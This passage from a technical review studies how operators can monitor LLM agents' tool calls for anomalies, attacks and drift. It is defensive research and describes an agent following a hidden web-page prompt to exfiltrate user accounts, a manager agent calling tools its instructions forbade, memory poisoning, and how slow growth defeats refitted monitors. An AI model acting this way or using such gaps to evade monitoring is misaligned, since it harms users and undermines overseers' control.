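An engineer can recover some structure by splitting each shell call into its commands and treating `grep`, `git` and `curl` as separate tools. Mak and colleagues found that commands for handling text and contacting web servers were more prominent in the simulated company than on the professional tasks, so the commands carry some information about the kind of work. But agents rarely run one simple command at a time. The median call contained four commands in the simulated company. On the professional tasks, it contained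 1.5 commands but 12 lines of code, because agents often wrote small programs inside the call. The command that runs such a program, for example `python`, is also a general-purpose tool, so an engineer learns as little from its name as from `bash`.

An agent acts through system calls, whatever it writes or runs. Zheng and colleagues' tool, *AgentSight*, records these calls using eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It also captures the messages between the agent and its language model, and links them to the calls using three clues: which process started which, how soon a call followed the model's response, and whether a file name or address from the response reappears in the call. On three coding tasks, it slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

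In one test, an agent was building a program, and the program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. *AgentSight* merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model flagged these as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

Such links can break when the effect comes later, for instance if an agent writes a script that another program runs overnight. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by attaching a lasting label to the processes, files and network connections that a model's response affects, so an engineer can trace a delayed action back to the response that caused it. The average slowdown was below 8%. Both tools collect data that a baseline could use, but neither shows how well one would work.

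This approach uses the same kind of data that Forrest and colleagues used in 1996. Their table for `sendmail` soon stopped growing because all the calls came from one program. But an agent with a shell can start any program on the computer or write a new one, so a single table for the agent might never stop growing.

The programs that the agent starts do have fixed code, and an engineer could fit a separate baseline to each. Such baselines might detect an attack that makes `git` misbehave, but they would miss an agent that uses `curl` normally to send out customer records. To catch that, the monitor has to model which files and addresses the agent uses. Zheng and colleagues warn that, without the model's messages, even these events are not enough to tell an agent writing a data analysis script from one writing malicious code.

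### Fixed workflows and open-ended agents

Many agents in use have much less freedom than a coding agent. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the agents in 16 of 20 case studies followed workflows that developers had set in advance. One agent always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it decides only how to carry out each step. In the study's survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene.

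Vu and colleagues built a small example of such a workflow, a coffee shop with four agents for orders, stock, drinks and refunds. Standard software for analysing business processes turned 371 sessions into a clear map of which agent called which tool and when it handed over to another. Still, for similar orders, the agent that made the drinks estimated the preparation time in 13 sessions and skipped this step in 4. A baseline can easily allow for this variation, since the two choices would have surprises of 0.27 and 1.45. But the sessions came from a workshop in which the researchers deliberately caused some failures, so they don't show how regular a real shop would be.

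Agents do not always keep to their workflow, either. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a toy calculator 290 times on the same formula. One agent broke up the formula, another calculated, and a manager delegated the work. The manager's instructions prohibited it from calling the calculation tools, but it called them in most runs. A baseline fitted to these runs would treat the breach as normal and assign a lower probability to a run in which the manager obeyed. Fournier and colleagues therefore use a language model to check whether the written instructions account for each branch in the traces. In this case, the developer could simply give the manager no tools.

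The evidence supports different baselines for different kinds of agent:

| Agent | Usable structure | What to model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, narrow tools | strong | order of calls, arguments and responses at each step |
| Narrow tools, free choice of order | moderate, and dependent on the task | the same, with a separate chain for each task where possible |
| Coding or research agent with a shell or browser | weak at the level of tool names | files, network addresses, started programs, failures |

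Even for the last group, some simple measures can work. The longest session in Yuan and colleagues' study, at 786 turns, came from a model that kept retrying failed edits. On that set of tasks, 95.4% of the model's 2,757 attempts to edit a file failed, and a count of errors would have revealed the problem. The agents in the AISI incident could also run almost any command, and a network connection through Tor exposed them.

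## What happens when the model, prompt, tools or workload change?

Even a very regular agent breaks the stationarity assumption when its model, instructions, tools or workload change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds the retrieval system, feedback from users and the policy on refusals to the places where a change can begin. The changes leave different marks in a monitor's scores:

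| Change | Likely effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| New model version or reworded prompt | many scores shift at once, from the moment of release |
| New tool | calls to that tool score very high, other calls much as before |
| Unannounced change by the model's provider | like a new version, but with no release to explain it |
| Shifting workload | averages move over weeks as familiar calls occur in new proportions |
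| Growing memory | a similar slow movement, at a different pace in each copy of the agent |

### Abrupt changes

Whether a monitor detects a new model depends on which score it uses. In the support agent's baseline, a reply follows `read_ticket` 70% of the time and a search 25%, and the average surprise of the next call is 0.76. Suppose a new model is more thorough, so it searches 50% of the time and replies 45%. The average rises to 1.02, but exports are as rare as before, so a monitor that flags single calls with a surprise above 5 raises no more alarms than before. If the new model is hastier, replying 90% of the time and searching 5%, the average falls to 0.56, so the changed agent looks more normal than the old one by this score.

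Real model versions differ at least this much. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs by coding agents. On the same 110 tasks and with the same surrounding software, GPT-5.4 took 24.4 actions on average and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 averaged 47.2 and 47.6, so a count of calls would not have distinguished them. But Opus 4.6 used a command that prints selected lines for 6.9% of its file reads, and Opus 5 used it for 57.7%, so a baseline built on the arguments of shell calls would have detected the upgrade.

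Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest level, its average number of actions rose from 24.2 to 43.4. The surrounding software also matters. Opus 4.7 used a built-in editing tool for 37.0% of its edits in one program and 92.4% in another.

The old baseline may not fit a new version of an agent, even if the new version solves as many tasks as the old one. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that ran different models in the same software and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. In 96.7% of the pairs, the agents differed detectably on at least three of six measures, such as the number of actions and the share spent exploring. When the researchers split a single agent's repeated runs into two halves and compared them, the halves differed detectably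 on at least three measures only 0.78% of the time.

New tools cause a different problem. Abbasi and colleagues measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also occurred in training. As they lowered it, the ranking of their detectors changed at around 50% coverage and reversed below that, so the best detector for familiar tools was a poor choice for unfamiliar ones. One detector, a neural network that reads the sequence of tools, represents every unknown tool by the same placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the network never learned what it meant. Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names in training with the placeholder removed that network's reversal. Thresholds set on the old tools also failed. Abbasi and colleagues trained these detectors on labelled attacks. A baseline doesn't use such labels, but it has a similar gap unless an engineer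 reserves some probability for tools outside its list.

A tool can also change while its name and version number stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sent the same test requests to 59 published tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed even though the researchers had fixed their versions. In the support agent's log, such a change would make the tool's responses surprising even though the agent behaved as before. *ProbeID* therefore stores trusted responses to a set of test requests and compares later responses with them. This detects a changed tool only if one of the requests triggers the difference.

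### A new version has no history

*agentnorm* keeps a separate baseline for each version of each agent, so a new prompt, model or set of tools starts a new baseline. This prevents a burst of alarms after every release, but it creates a cold start, a period in which the new version has too little history to form a baseline. The library's developers write that agent versions change weekly, which would make cold starts the norm.

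In a test without any special treatment, detectors fitted to one population of agents raised an alarm on every harmless run from a real agent that was not in the fitting data.

| Detector | Harmless runs flagged | Remedy | Flagged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data returned | 0% | pool | 0% |
| Order of calls | 0% | pool | 0% |
| Access to another customer's data | 0% | assert | 0% |
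| Tool never used before | 100% | pool | 0% |
| Number of calls | 53.6% | suppress | switched off |

The data-volume detector used partial pooling, so it compared the new agent with what was normal across the group. The unfamiliar-tool detector only checked whether the agent had used a tool before, so it will flag the first run in which any new agent calls a tool, even if the run is harmless.

The developers chose a remedy for each detector. Where agents are comparable, the library pools their data, so a tool that is common in the group no longer counts as strange. Another remedy is to "assert", or check a rule that needs no history, such as whether the session was entitled to a customer's data. Call counts are not comparable between a sorting agent and a report-writing agent, so the library suppresses the call-count detector and reports it as not yet calibrated.

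In the developers' simulated data, suppression caused the monitor to miss all 1,000 runs with bursts or extra calls when the agent's version was new. (The documentation lists the order of calls among the pooled detectors, but says the library suppressed it too in this experiment.) If a badly worded new prompt caused a support agent to get stuck in a loop, the monitor would therefore raise no alarm in the days after the release, when such faults are presumably most likely.

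The evidence for the remedy is weak. The real traffic consisted of tens of runs from one deployment. A monitor that raises no alarm in 30 harmless runs, for example, could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 10%. The developers also report that recall stayed at 100% with the remedy, but they had generated the attacks themselves. The evidence for the original failure is stronger, because the failure follows from how the detector for unfamiliar tools works and does not depend on the sample size.

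### How long does relearning take?

A new version's baseline also needs time to become reliable. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, or 0.2% for each of its five detectors, *agentnorm* needs at least 500 sessions to set the thresholds. At 50 sessions a day, that takes ten days. If releases are weekly, each version gets only 350 sessions, and the monitor never reaches the intended false-alarm rate.

| Sessions per day | Days to reach 500 | Share of a weekly release left with proper thresholds |
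|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | none |
| 100 | 5 | 29% |
| 500 | 1 | 86% |

These figures are optimistic because fitting the baseline also requires sessions. If three quarters of the sessions go to fitting the baseline and one quarter to setting thresholds, the company needs 2,000 sessions, or 40 days at 50 a day. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline, which is also longer than a weekly release cycle.

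The company could accept more false alarms. With 350 sessions, it can limit each of the five detectors to a false-alarm rate of one in 350, which adds up to about 1.4%. It could also pool sessions from the new and old versions, which works if little has changed. That may be reasonable after a reworded greeting, but Badertdinov and Golubev's results suggest that it is risky after a change of model.

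*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter procedure for a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a reference path. When the provider releases a new model version, the operator suspends the agent, discards the old reference and the recent data, builds a new reference and reinstates the agent only after it passes validation. This avoids a period when the agent runs with a meaningless reference. But the agent serves no customers while suspended, so the new reference has to be built from test tasks, which may not match the real workload.

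### Changes that nobody announced

All of this assumes that the operator knows about the change. Most companies use a language model through a provider's servers, and the provider can change the model without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chatbot Grok ran with improperly modified instructions three times in 2025. That year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

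*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months. It found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models, or about one change per model every 14 months. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, and none affected OpenAI's 19 models. The researchers also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, so those earlier changes remain unconfirmed.

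*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that eight runs of an experiment with a fixed version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in May 2026, but eight identical runs in June showed none. The researchers think an unannounced update to the model is the only plausible explanation. However, this is a single case, and a fault in the experiment could also explain an effect of exactly zero in all eight runs.

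An operator can test for a changed model by keeping the questions constant. The operator sends a fixed set of prompts, stores the answers, sends the same prompts later and tests whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed this into a two-sample test. It measures the distance between the two distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy,

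MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are earlier answers to a prompt, z and z′ are later ones, and k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. For a simple example, suppose a prompt has one-word answers and k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. In May the model answers "yes" 80% of the time, and in June 20%. Two answers from the same month agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and answers from different months agree with probability 0.32. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.72. If the model had not changed, it would be 0.

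Small samples can differ by chance, so the operator needs to estimate how large a difference chance can produce. One method is to pool the May and June answers, split them at random many times and recalculate the discrepancy for each split. If the actual discrepancy exceeds 95% of those from the random splits, the operator concludes that the model has changed. When the model has not changed, the operator will wrongly conclude that it has about 5% of the time.

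Gao and colleagues detected changes such as watermarking and reduced numerical precision with a median probability of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. They then compared 31 hosted Llama models with Meta's published weights and found that 11 differed. Each test cost less than a dollar.

Subtler changes are harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test had less than a 20% chance of detecting reduced precision in smaller models, and that differences in the software that runs a model could cause false results. On a benchmark of very small modifications, Chauvin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.67 for Gao and colleagues' test and 0.915 for their own, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to its first token. Hourly checks with their test cost about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the hosted models they could reach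 on one large platform return these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method needs only the model's visible answers. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model changes which one it outputs.

*agentnorm* includes a simpler version that compares the style of one earlier and one later answer to each prompt. With five prompts, it cannot detect a change at the 5% level. The earlier and later answers can be swapped in 32 ways, but these form pairs with the same discrepancy, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%. The test distinguished Claude Haiku 4.5 from Amazon's Nova Lite 46.6% of the time with ten prompts, 96.0% with 20, and every time with 50. A quiet update to one model would probably be harder to detect than a switch between two companies' models. The test almost never reported a change when the same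 model retrieved different documents, so it can help distinguish a change in the model from a change in its surroundings.

None of these tests shows whether a changed model uses tools differently. A single fine-tuning step may be detectable but make no difference to a support agent. A more direct test would give the agent fixed tasks with stored tool responses and compare its calls before and after the change. Badertdinov and Golubev's comparison of agents with themselves suggests this could work, at least with about a hundred tasks and several runs of each.

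### Gradual changes

Statisticians have long studied how to find the moment at which a stream of data changes. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is the latest score, m its normal average and k an allowance for small variations. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. Suppose the support agent's average surprise after `read_ticket` jumps from 0.76 to 1.02, as with the more thorough model. With k = 0.13, S grows by 0.13 per call on average and reaches a limit of 5 after about 40 calls. If the average instead rises by 0.01 a week, S tends to grow only after 13 weeks, when the total rise exceeds k.

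Sometimes there is no normal period to compare with. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied a decline that grows with the length of a conversation. The decline starts at the first turn, so the data that should define normal behaviour already contain it. The best detector found the decline in 6.7% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is hardly better than chance.

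*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses the term "agent drift" for a similar decline in groups of agents. It reports that, in a simulation of 847 workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and reduced task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence that deployed agents decline at this rate, or at all. The baseline is the first 20 interactions of each workflow, far less data than the 500 sessions that *agentnorm* needs for strict thresholds.

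There is better evidence that an agent's memory can change its behaviour. Many agents store notes from past sessions and retrieve some of them for new tasks, so two copies of the support agent with the same model and prompt can come to behave differently. An attacker can also plant a note. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "memory drift" when a misleading or malicious memory diverts an agent.

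To find out which memory is responsible for an agent's behaviour, the researchers return to the moment before an action, neutralise one memory and let the agent continue. They check whether its next action changes, whether an attack or policy violation disappears, and whether a failed task now succeeds. They run each comparison three times and take the majority result. This is far too slow for live use, so they train a smaller language model to predict the results from what is known before the action. In live use, another model rewrites any memory that the predictor rates as risky.

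On three benchmarks, the predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. In a separate test with three kinds of attack on three sets of tasks, *DriftGuard* reduced attack success rates from 20–77% to 3–6%. It added 1.52 seconds per task, compared with 6.19 seconds for the next fastest defence. Tasks also succeeded more often than without a defence.

In one test on the hardest benchmark, about 4% of memories were harmful. With a false-positive rate of 10%, *DriftGuard*'s predictor found 55% of them, so roughly four in five of the memories it flagged would be harmless. A false warning does limited damage because *DriftGuard* rewrites memories and tries to keep their useful content. Pan and colleagues note that they neutralised only one memory at a time, so they could miss memories that are harmful only in combination. *DriftGuard* needs the text of the memories and examples of attacks, so little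 can be inferred from its results about whether a baseline fitted to tool calls would detect a slow change.

### When to refit the baseline

*Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Abnormal AI in which nearly half of respondents called their organisation "not at all effective" at maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective.

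AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends refitting on recent data, using weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. But a baseline refitted this way will also come to treat misbehaviour as normal if the misbehaviour grows slowly enough.

Suppose exports make up 0.5% of the calls after `read_ticket`, and their share grows by a fifth every week. Under a frozen baseline, each export scores 5.30, above the threshold of 5, and after ten weeks there are about six times as many alarms. With weekly refitting, the score falls to 5.12 after one week of growth and 4.93 after two, so exports stop raising alarms even as their share rises to 3.1%. The tool names and counts would be the same whether the growth came from an attacker or from customers asking for copies of their data. If it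 came from an attacker, the frozen baseline's alarms are correct and the refitted model has learned to treat the attack as normal. If it came from customers, the alarms are false.

Human review can help decide what the baseline should learn. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system that detects when an agent departs from its expected role, lets users mark each alert as right or wrong. Before adopting a retrained baseline, it compares the new baseline with the old one on a fixed set of test cases. This guards against a careless refit, but users mainly label alerts, and misbehaviour that grows slowly may never trigger one. In the export example, comparing each new baseline with the original would help more, because a sixfold increase over ten weeks is obvious even if no single week stands out.

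An operator can also narrow down the cause before refitting by checking the release log for changes to the prompt and tools, rerunning fixed prompts to detect a changed model, and resending stored test requests to detect a changed tool. A shift that coincides with one of these changes is a good reason to start a new baseline. If all three checks find nothing, the likely causes are the workload, the agent's memory or its own conduct, and someone has to read a sample of the sessions before the new behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

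## Which attacks do detectors trained on tool-call records catch?

Researchers have trained several detectors on records of agents' tool calls. Most of them learned from sessions labelled as harmless or attacked, which gives them an advantage over a baseline fitted only to normal behaviour, with no examples of attacks. Their results still help show which parts of a session carry evidence of an attack.

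### Sessions as graphs

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, studied sessions that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each session became a graph with one node for each tool call. Links join consecutive calls, and they also join a call to a later one whose arguments repeat text from the start of the earlier call's response. In the support agent's session about the double charge, the first search returned ticket 90212 and the final reply went to the same ticket, so a link would join those two calls even though three others lie between them.

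Zavrak described the nodes in two ways:

- The metadata version contains the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments.
- The content version contains one embedding of the arguments and one of the response. Each embedding covers only the first 512 characters of the text, so an instruction planted further down a long response would not affect it.

A graph neural network called GraphSAGE then updates each node's numbers using those of the nodes linked to it. After two rounds, the network takes the average and the maximum over all nodes and uses these to classify the session as harmless or attacked.

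The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions on 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or handling files. About four fifths of the attacks falsify both a tool's arguments and its response, and the rest falsify one or the other. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who check agents' tool calls against formal specifications, describe a rebuilt RAS-Eval with 200 normal tasks and 800 attack tasks, so Zavrak's results may not hold for the current version.

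### Metadata and content

Zavrak tested the detectors on tasks that did not appear in training.

| Detector | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | metadata | 0.640 |
| GraphSAGE | content | 0.917 |
| Neural network without the graph | content | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression | content | 0.917 |
| XGBoost | content | 0.975 |

Switching from metadata to content made far more difference than the choice of model. The best detector, XGBoost, caught 92.7% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.1%. It is a tree ensemble, a combination of many decision trees that each sort sessions by a series of yes-or-no questions. It received only the average and the maximum of the calls' embeddings, so it had no information about the order of the calls.

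Metadata did badly partly because RAS-Eval's attacks mostly change the values inside calls and leave the choice of tools alone. A hijacked agent that takes extra actions leaves more traces in the metadata. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions redirect an agent. A network that used only tool names, argument counts and response lengths reached an AUROC of 0.840, while a detector that read the text reached 0.996. Zavrak's metadata was also sparse, with no counts of calls or failures, and the result varied widely between the three data splits (a standard deviation of 0.106).

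The content scores are probably too high, because the harmless sessions come from eight language models while every attacked session comes from glm-4-flash. A detector that reads the arguments could score well partly by recognising that model's style. Zavrak checked that metadata does not reveal which model produced a session, but acknowledges that content might.

### Tasks the detector has seen before

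Most studies split their sessions into training and test sets at random, so the same tasks appear in both. Zavrak measured the effect of this overlap with a second graph network, GAT.

| Input | AUROC on new tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The detector trained on metadata had mostly learned to recognise the tasks, which is why it did well with a random split. Suppose most attacks on the support agent in the training data happened during requests for customer records, and most harmless sessions were complaints. A detector that flagged every export would do well on similar sessions without having learned anything about attacks. In RAS-Eval, different tasks use different tools, so the tools' names help to identify the task. The hash probably makes this even easier, because it is the same whenever the arguments are the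 same.

Testing a detector on new tasks is a strict test only if those tasks come with new tools. Abbasi and colleagues held out tasks from AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of hijacked and harmless sessions. All the tasks in a domain share one set of tools, and a detector that only counted calls to each tool had an AUROC of 0.788 on the new tasks and 0.777 on the familiar ones.

### Attacks that change only an argument

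Zavrak also broke down GraphSAGE's recall on RAS-Eval by what the attack had altered.

| Altered part | Attacked sessions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 86.9% |
| Responses only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

The last row covers only 57 sessions, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 50%. Zavrak doesn't give this breakdown for XGBoost, which might do better. But the low figure is easy to explain, since replacing one file path or document number with another barely changes the embedding, and harmless sessions contain new paths and numbers all the time.

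The central difficulty in monitoring tool calls is that an attack can change the arguments without changing the order of the tools. The order is the most predictable part of what an agent does, and it varied much less than the arguments in Yagubyan's repeated runs, so a baseline can describe it well. But if an attacker gets the support agent to read another customer's ticket, only the ticket number changes. Ticket numbers differ from session to session anyway, so a new one does not indicate an attack.

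Adding each value's origin to the argument term may help more than a better embedding. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records these origins and whether a tool's response came from a trusted source, then blocks actions that do not fit known legitimate patterns. These checks would not help if the attacker had put another customer's ticket number into search results that the system trusts.

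### A harder benchmark

Zavrak's detectors did much worse on ATBench, a collection of about 1,000 sessions that use 1,954 different tools. Half of the sessions are unsafe. The best detector there, a random forest (another tree ensemble), had an AUROC of 0.784. It caught 61.3% of the unsafe sessions and raised false alarms on 21.1% of the safe ones.

Language models wrote the sessions in ATBench, including the tools' responses, and people then checked the labels (Li, Luo and colleagues, *ATBench*, 2026), although Zavrak describes the dataset as real-world data. The dataset includes safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, and in some of the safe versions the agent meets the danger and handles it correctly. To succeed, a detector therefore has to recognise how the agent responded to the danger, not just the topic or a suspicious instruction.

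This was hard even for language models that read the whole session. GPT-5.4, the best of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested, caught 87.1% of the unsafe sessions, but only 68.5% of the sessions it flagged were unsafe. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that weak embeddings are not the only reason for Zavrak's lower score on ATBench.

Zavrak also combined the two datasets with 832 harmless sessions from a third source, and XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the combined data. The third source contributed no attacks, so a detector could learn to recognise its sessions and treat them all as harmless. Zavrak therefore does not take the score as evidence that more varied data improve detection.

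### Learning from harmless sessions alone

Zavrak also trained a network on harmless sessions before training it on any attacks. Each session's graph was copied twice, with some of the features and links hidden in each copy. The network learned to represent copies of the same session similarly and copies of different sessions differently. Zavrak then trained it further on labelled sessions and compared it with a network trained only on the labelled sessions.

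| Share of labels used | AUROC with pre-training | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.556 | 0.707 |
| 10% | 0.686 | 0.800 |
| 50% | 0.914 | 0.929 |
| 100% | 0.939 | 0.944 |

Pre-training did not reduce the need for labels, and it made detection worse when labels were few. Even 10% of the labels is roughly 350 labeled sessions, about 300 of them attacks, which is far more than most operators will have for their own agent.

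However, this experiment is weak evidence about the kind of baseline described in earlier sections. Zavrak always trained on labelled attacks before testing, and so never scored a session by how much it differed from the harmless ones. The pre-training was also different, because it taught the network to tell one harmless session from another, whereas a baseline has to learn what harmless sessions have in common.

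In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested simple detectors fitted only to good sessions. Advani embedded each step of a session, averaged the embeddings and applied three standard methods for finding outliers. Advani reports the results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is called the F-measure in the studies of logs.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
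| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

F1 depends on how common anomalies are in the test. Here 836 of 1,836 sessions were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every session would have a precision of 0.46, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.63. The last two methods scored lower than that, and their alarms were correct no more often than random ones. The variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, did better than chance. Its figures imply that it caught over half of the anomalies while flagging roughly 8% of the normal sessions.

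Advani blames the averaging. In a ten-step session, one strange step moves the average only a tenth of the way towards that step's value. Average surprise has the same weakness.

Trajectory Guard, Advani's own detector, processes the steps in order. One part compresses the sequence and reconstructs it, which works badly if the sequence is unlike those in training. Another part, trained to match task descriptions with the right sessions, checks whether the steps suit the task. Together they reached an F1 of 0.92. With only the reconstruction part, which is closer to a baseline for tool calls, F1 fell to 0.75 (on a separate validation set), so the task comparison accounted for much of the detector's performance.

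There are several reasons to expect a lower score in practice:

- GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good sessions. Some are obvious, such as closing the music app in the middle of a search for new music.
- Inserting steps also makes a session longer, which may itself give the anomaly away.
- The network learned only from good sessions, but Advani chose its threshold using anomalies that GPT-5 had made in the same way.

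Advani also reports a recall of 0.86 on RAS-Eval's attacks. But the test included no harmless RAS-Eval sessions, so it gives no false-positive rate. The detector had not trained on RAS-Eval and may have flagged many of the sessions just because they were unfamiliar.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests the same idea more strictly, but on failures rather than attacks. The agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In the failed runs, an agent typically stopped before finishing the task but gave a fluent answer and raised no error. The researchers fitted their detectors to 64 successful runs, then used them to look for the 596 failures.

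| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Rarity of the run's structure among successful runs | 0.619 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Distance of the model's internal activity from successful runs | 0.787 |

Counting steps worked better than comparing embeddings of the text. The best measure requires access to the language model's internals, which an operator who rents the model usually lacks. The embedding comparison did better within each business (0.694 for the airline and 0.612 for the shop), which supports fitting a separate baseline to each workflow.

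The text measure also depended heavily on which model played the customers. Its AUROC was 0.805 in an earlier set of runs with GPT-4o as the customers, but fell to 0.547 when Naagarajan and Streif switched to a smaller open model and kept the agent's settings the same. A monitor that relies on content may therefore fail when the customers change, even if the agent stays the same.

### Rules for order and meaning

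TraceAegis, the rule-based system by Liu and colleagues, is the existing method most similar to the compositional hierarchy. Both learn from normal sessions and check small parts of a session separately.

One of TraceAegis's two test agents directs patients to hospital departments. If a patient has ankle pain and anxiety, the agent consults both orthopaedics and psychiatry. TraceAegis uses its levels of tools to split this session into two units, one for each department, which share the same opening calls. A language model then writes a rule for each unit, for example that a sore knee leads to orthopaedics, and merges similar rules. For each new session, TraceAegis first checks whether each unit has occurred before. If it has, a language model checks whether the unit's conditions fit the rule.

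The second agent handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent, the researchers collected 1,300 normal sessions and made 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar sequence of tools, and the rest had a familiar sequence but included an action that didn't make sense, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The table gives the number detected with the language model DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers also tested on its own.

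| Agent | Detector | Unfamiliar sequences (of 150) | Wrong meanings (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 120 | 113 |
| Hospital | TraceAegis | 141 | 148 |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 143 | 84 |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis | 150 | 130 |

TraceAegis reached an F1 of 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. Its precision implies false alarms on about 3% and 7% of normal sessions, respectively. For the purchasing agent, it detected every unfamiliar sequence with all five language models tested, because checking the order needs little more than a list of familiar sequences. Detecting wrong meanings needs a model that can interpret the task, so the results varied much more between models, and TraceAegis found only 64 of 150 with the weakest one.

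F1 for the hospital agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756 when sessions were not split into units, because the rules mixed visits to several departments. Removing the rules for meaning lowered F1 only to 0.908.

These are the best results so far for a detector that learns from normal sessions, but the conditions were favourable. Both agents follow workflows that their developers fixed in advance. The same researchers designed the abnormal sessions, and the wrong meanings break exactly the kind of link that the rules store. A legitimate symptom might also break a rule if no past patient had reported it.

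A trial at a technology company was somewhat more realistic. The company's security testers attacked an agent that looks for weaknesses in software, and TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 sessions in which they had disturbed the sequence. That agent also follows five set stages, and Liu and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate for the trial.

### Labelled mistakes

TrajAD, by a different team led by a Liu, is a small language model trained to find mistakes rather than attacks. It reads a session, including the agent's written reasoning, and identifies the first faulty step. The researchers copied 31,742 successful sessions, introduced an error into each copy and had a language model write the rest of it. They trained TrajAD on 90% of the sessions and tested it on the other 10%.

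TrajAD reached a macro-F1 of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for anomalous and normal sessions.) The training improved the score for finding the faulty step much more, from 5.5% to 53.8%. When the researchers left all tasks set in simulated physical environments out of the training data and then tested on those tasks, macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as when the tasks were included.

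The transfer to new tasks is encouraging, but the detector could be recognising the style of the researchers' language model, which would be the same in every kind of task. That model wrote endings only for the anomalous sessions. The researchers also don't mention keeping the two versions of a session on the same side of the split, so TrajAD may have been trained on one version and tested on the other.

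### Too few harmless examples

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model to recognise attacks that develop over several steps. Del Rosario estimates that about 90% of the training data concerned attacks. The model's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice security questions rose from 42.9% before training to 74.3% after.

It did badly on actual records, though. Del Rosario tested it on 30 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, half of them harmless. The model labelled 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five suspicious. It labelled only 9 of the 15 attacks malicious. With so few traces, the true false-positive rate could be from about 40% to 85%, but even 40% would make the detector useless as an automatic alarm.

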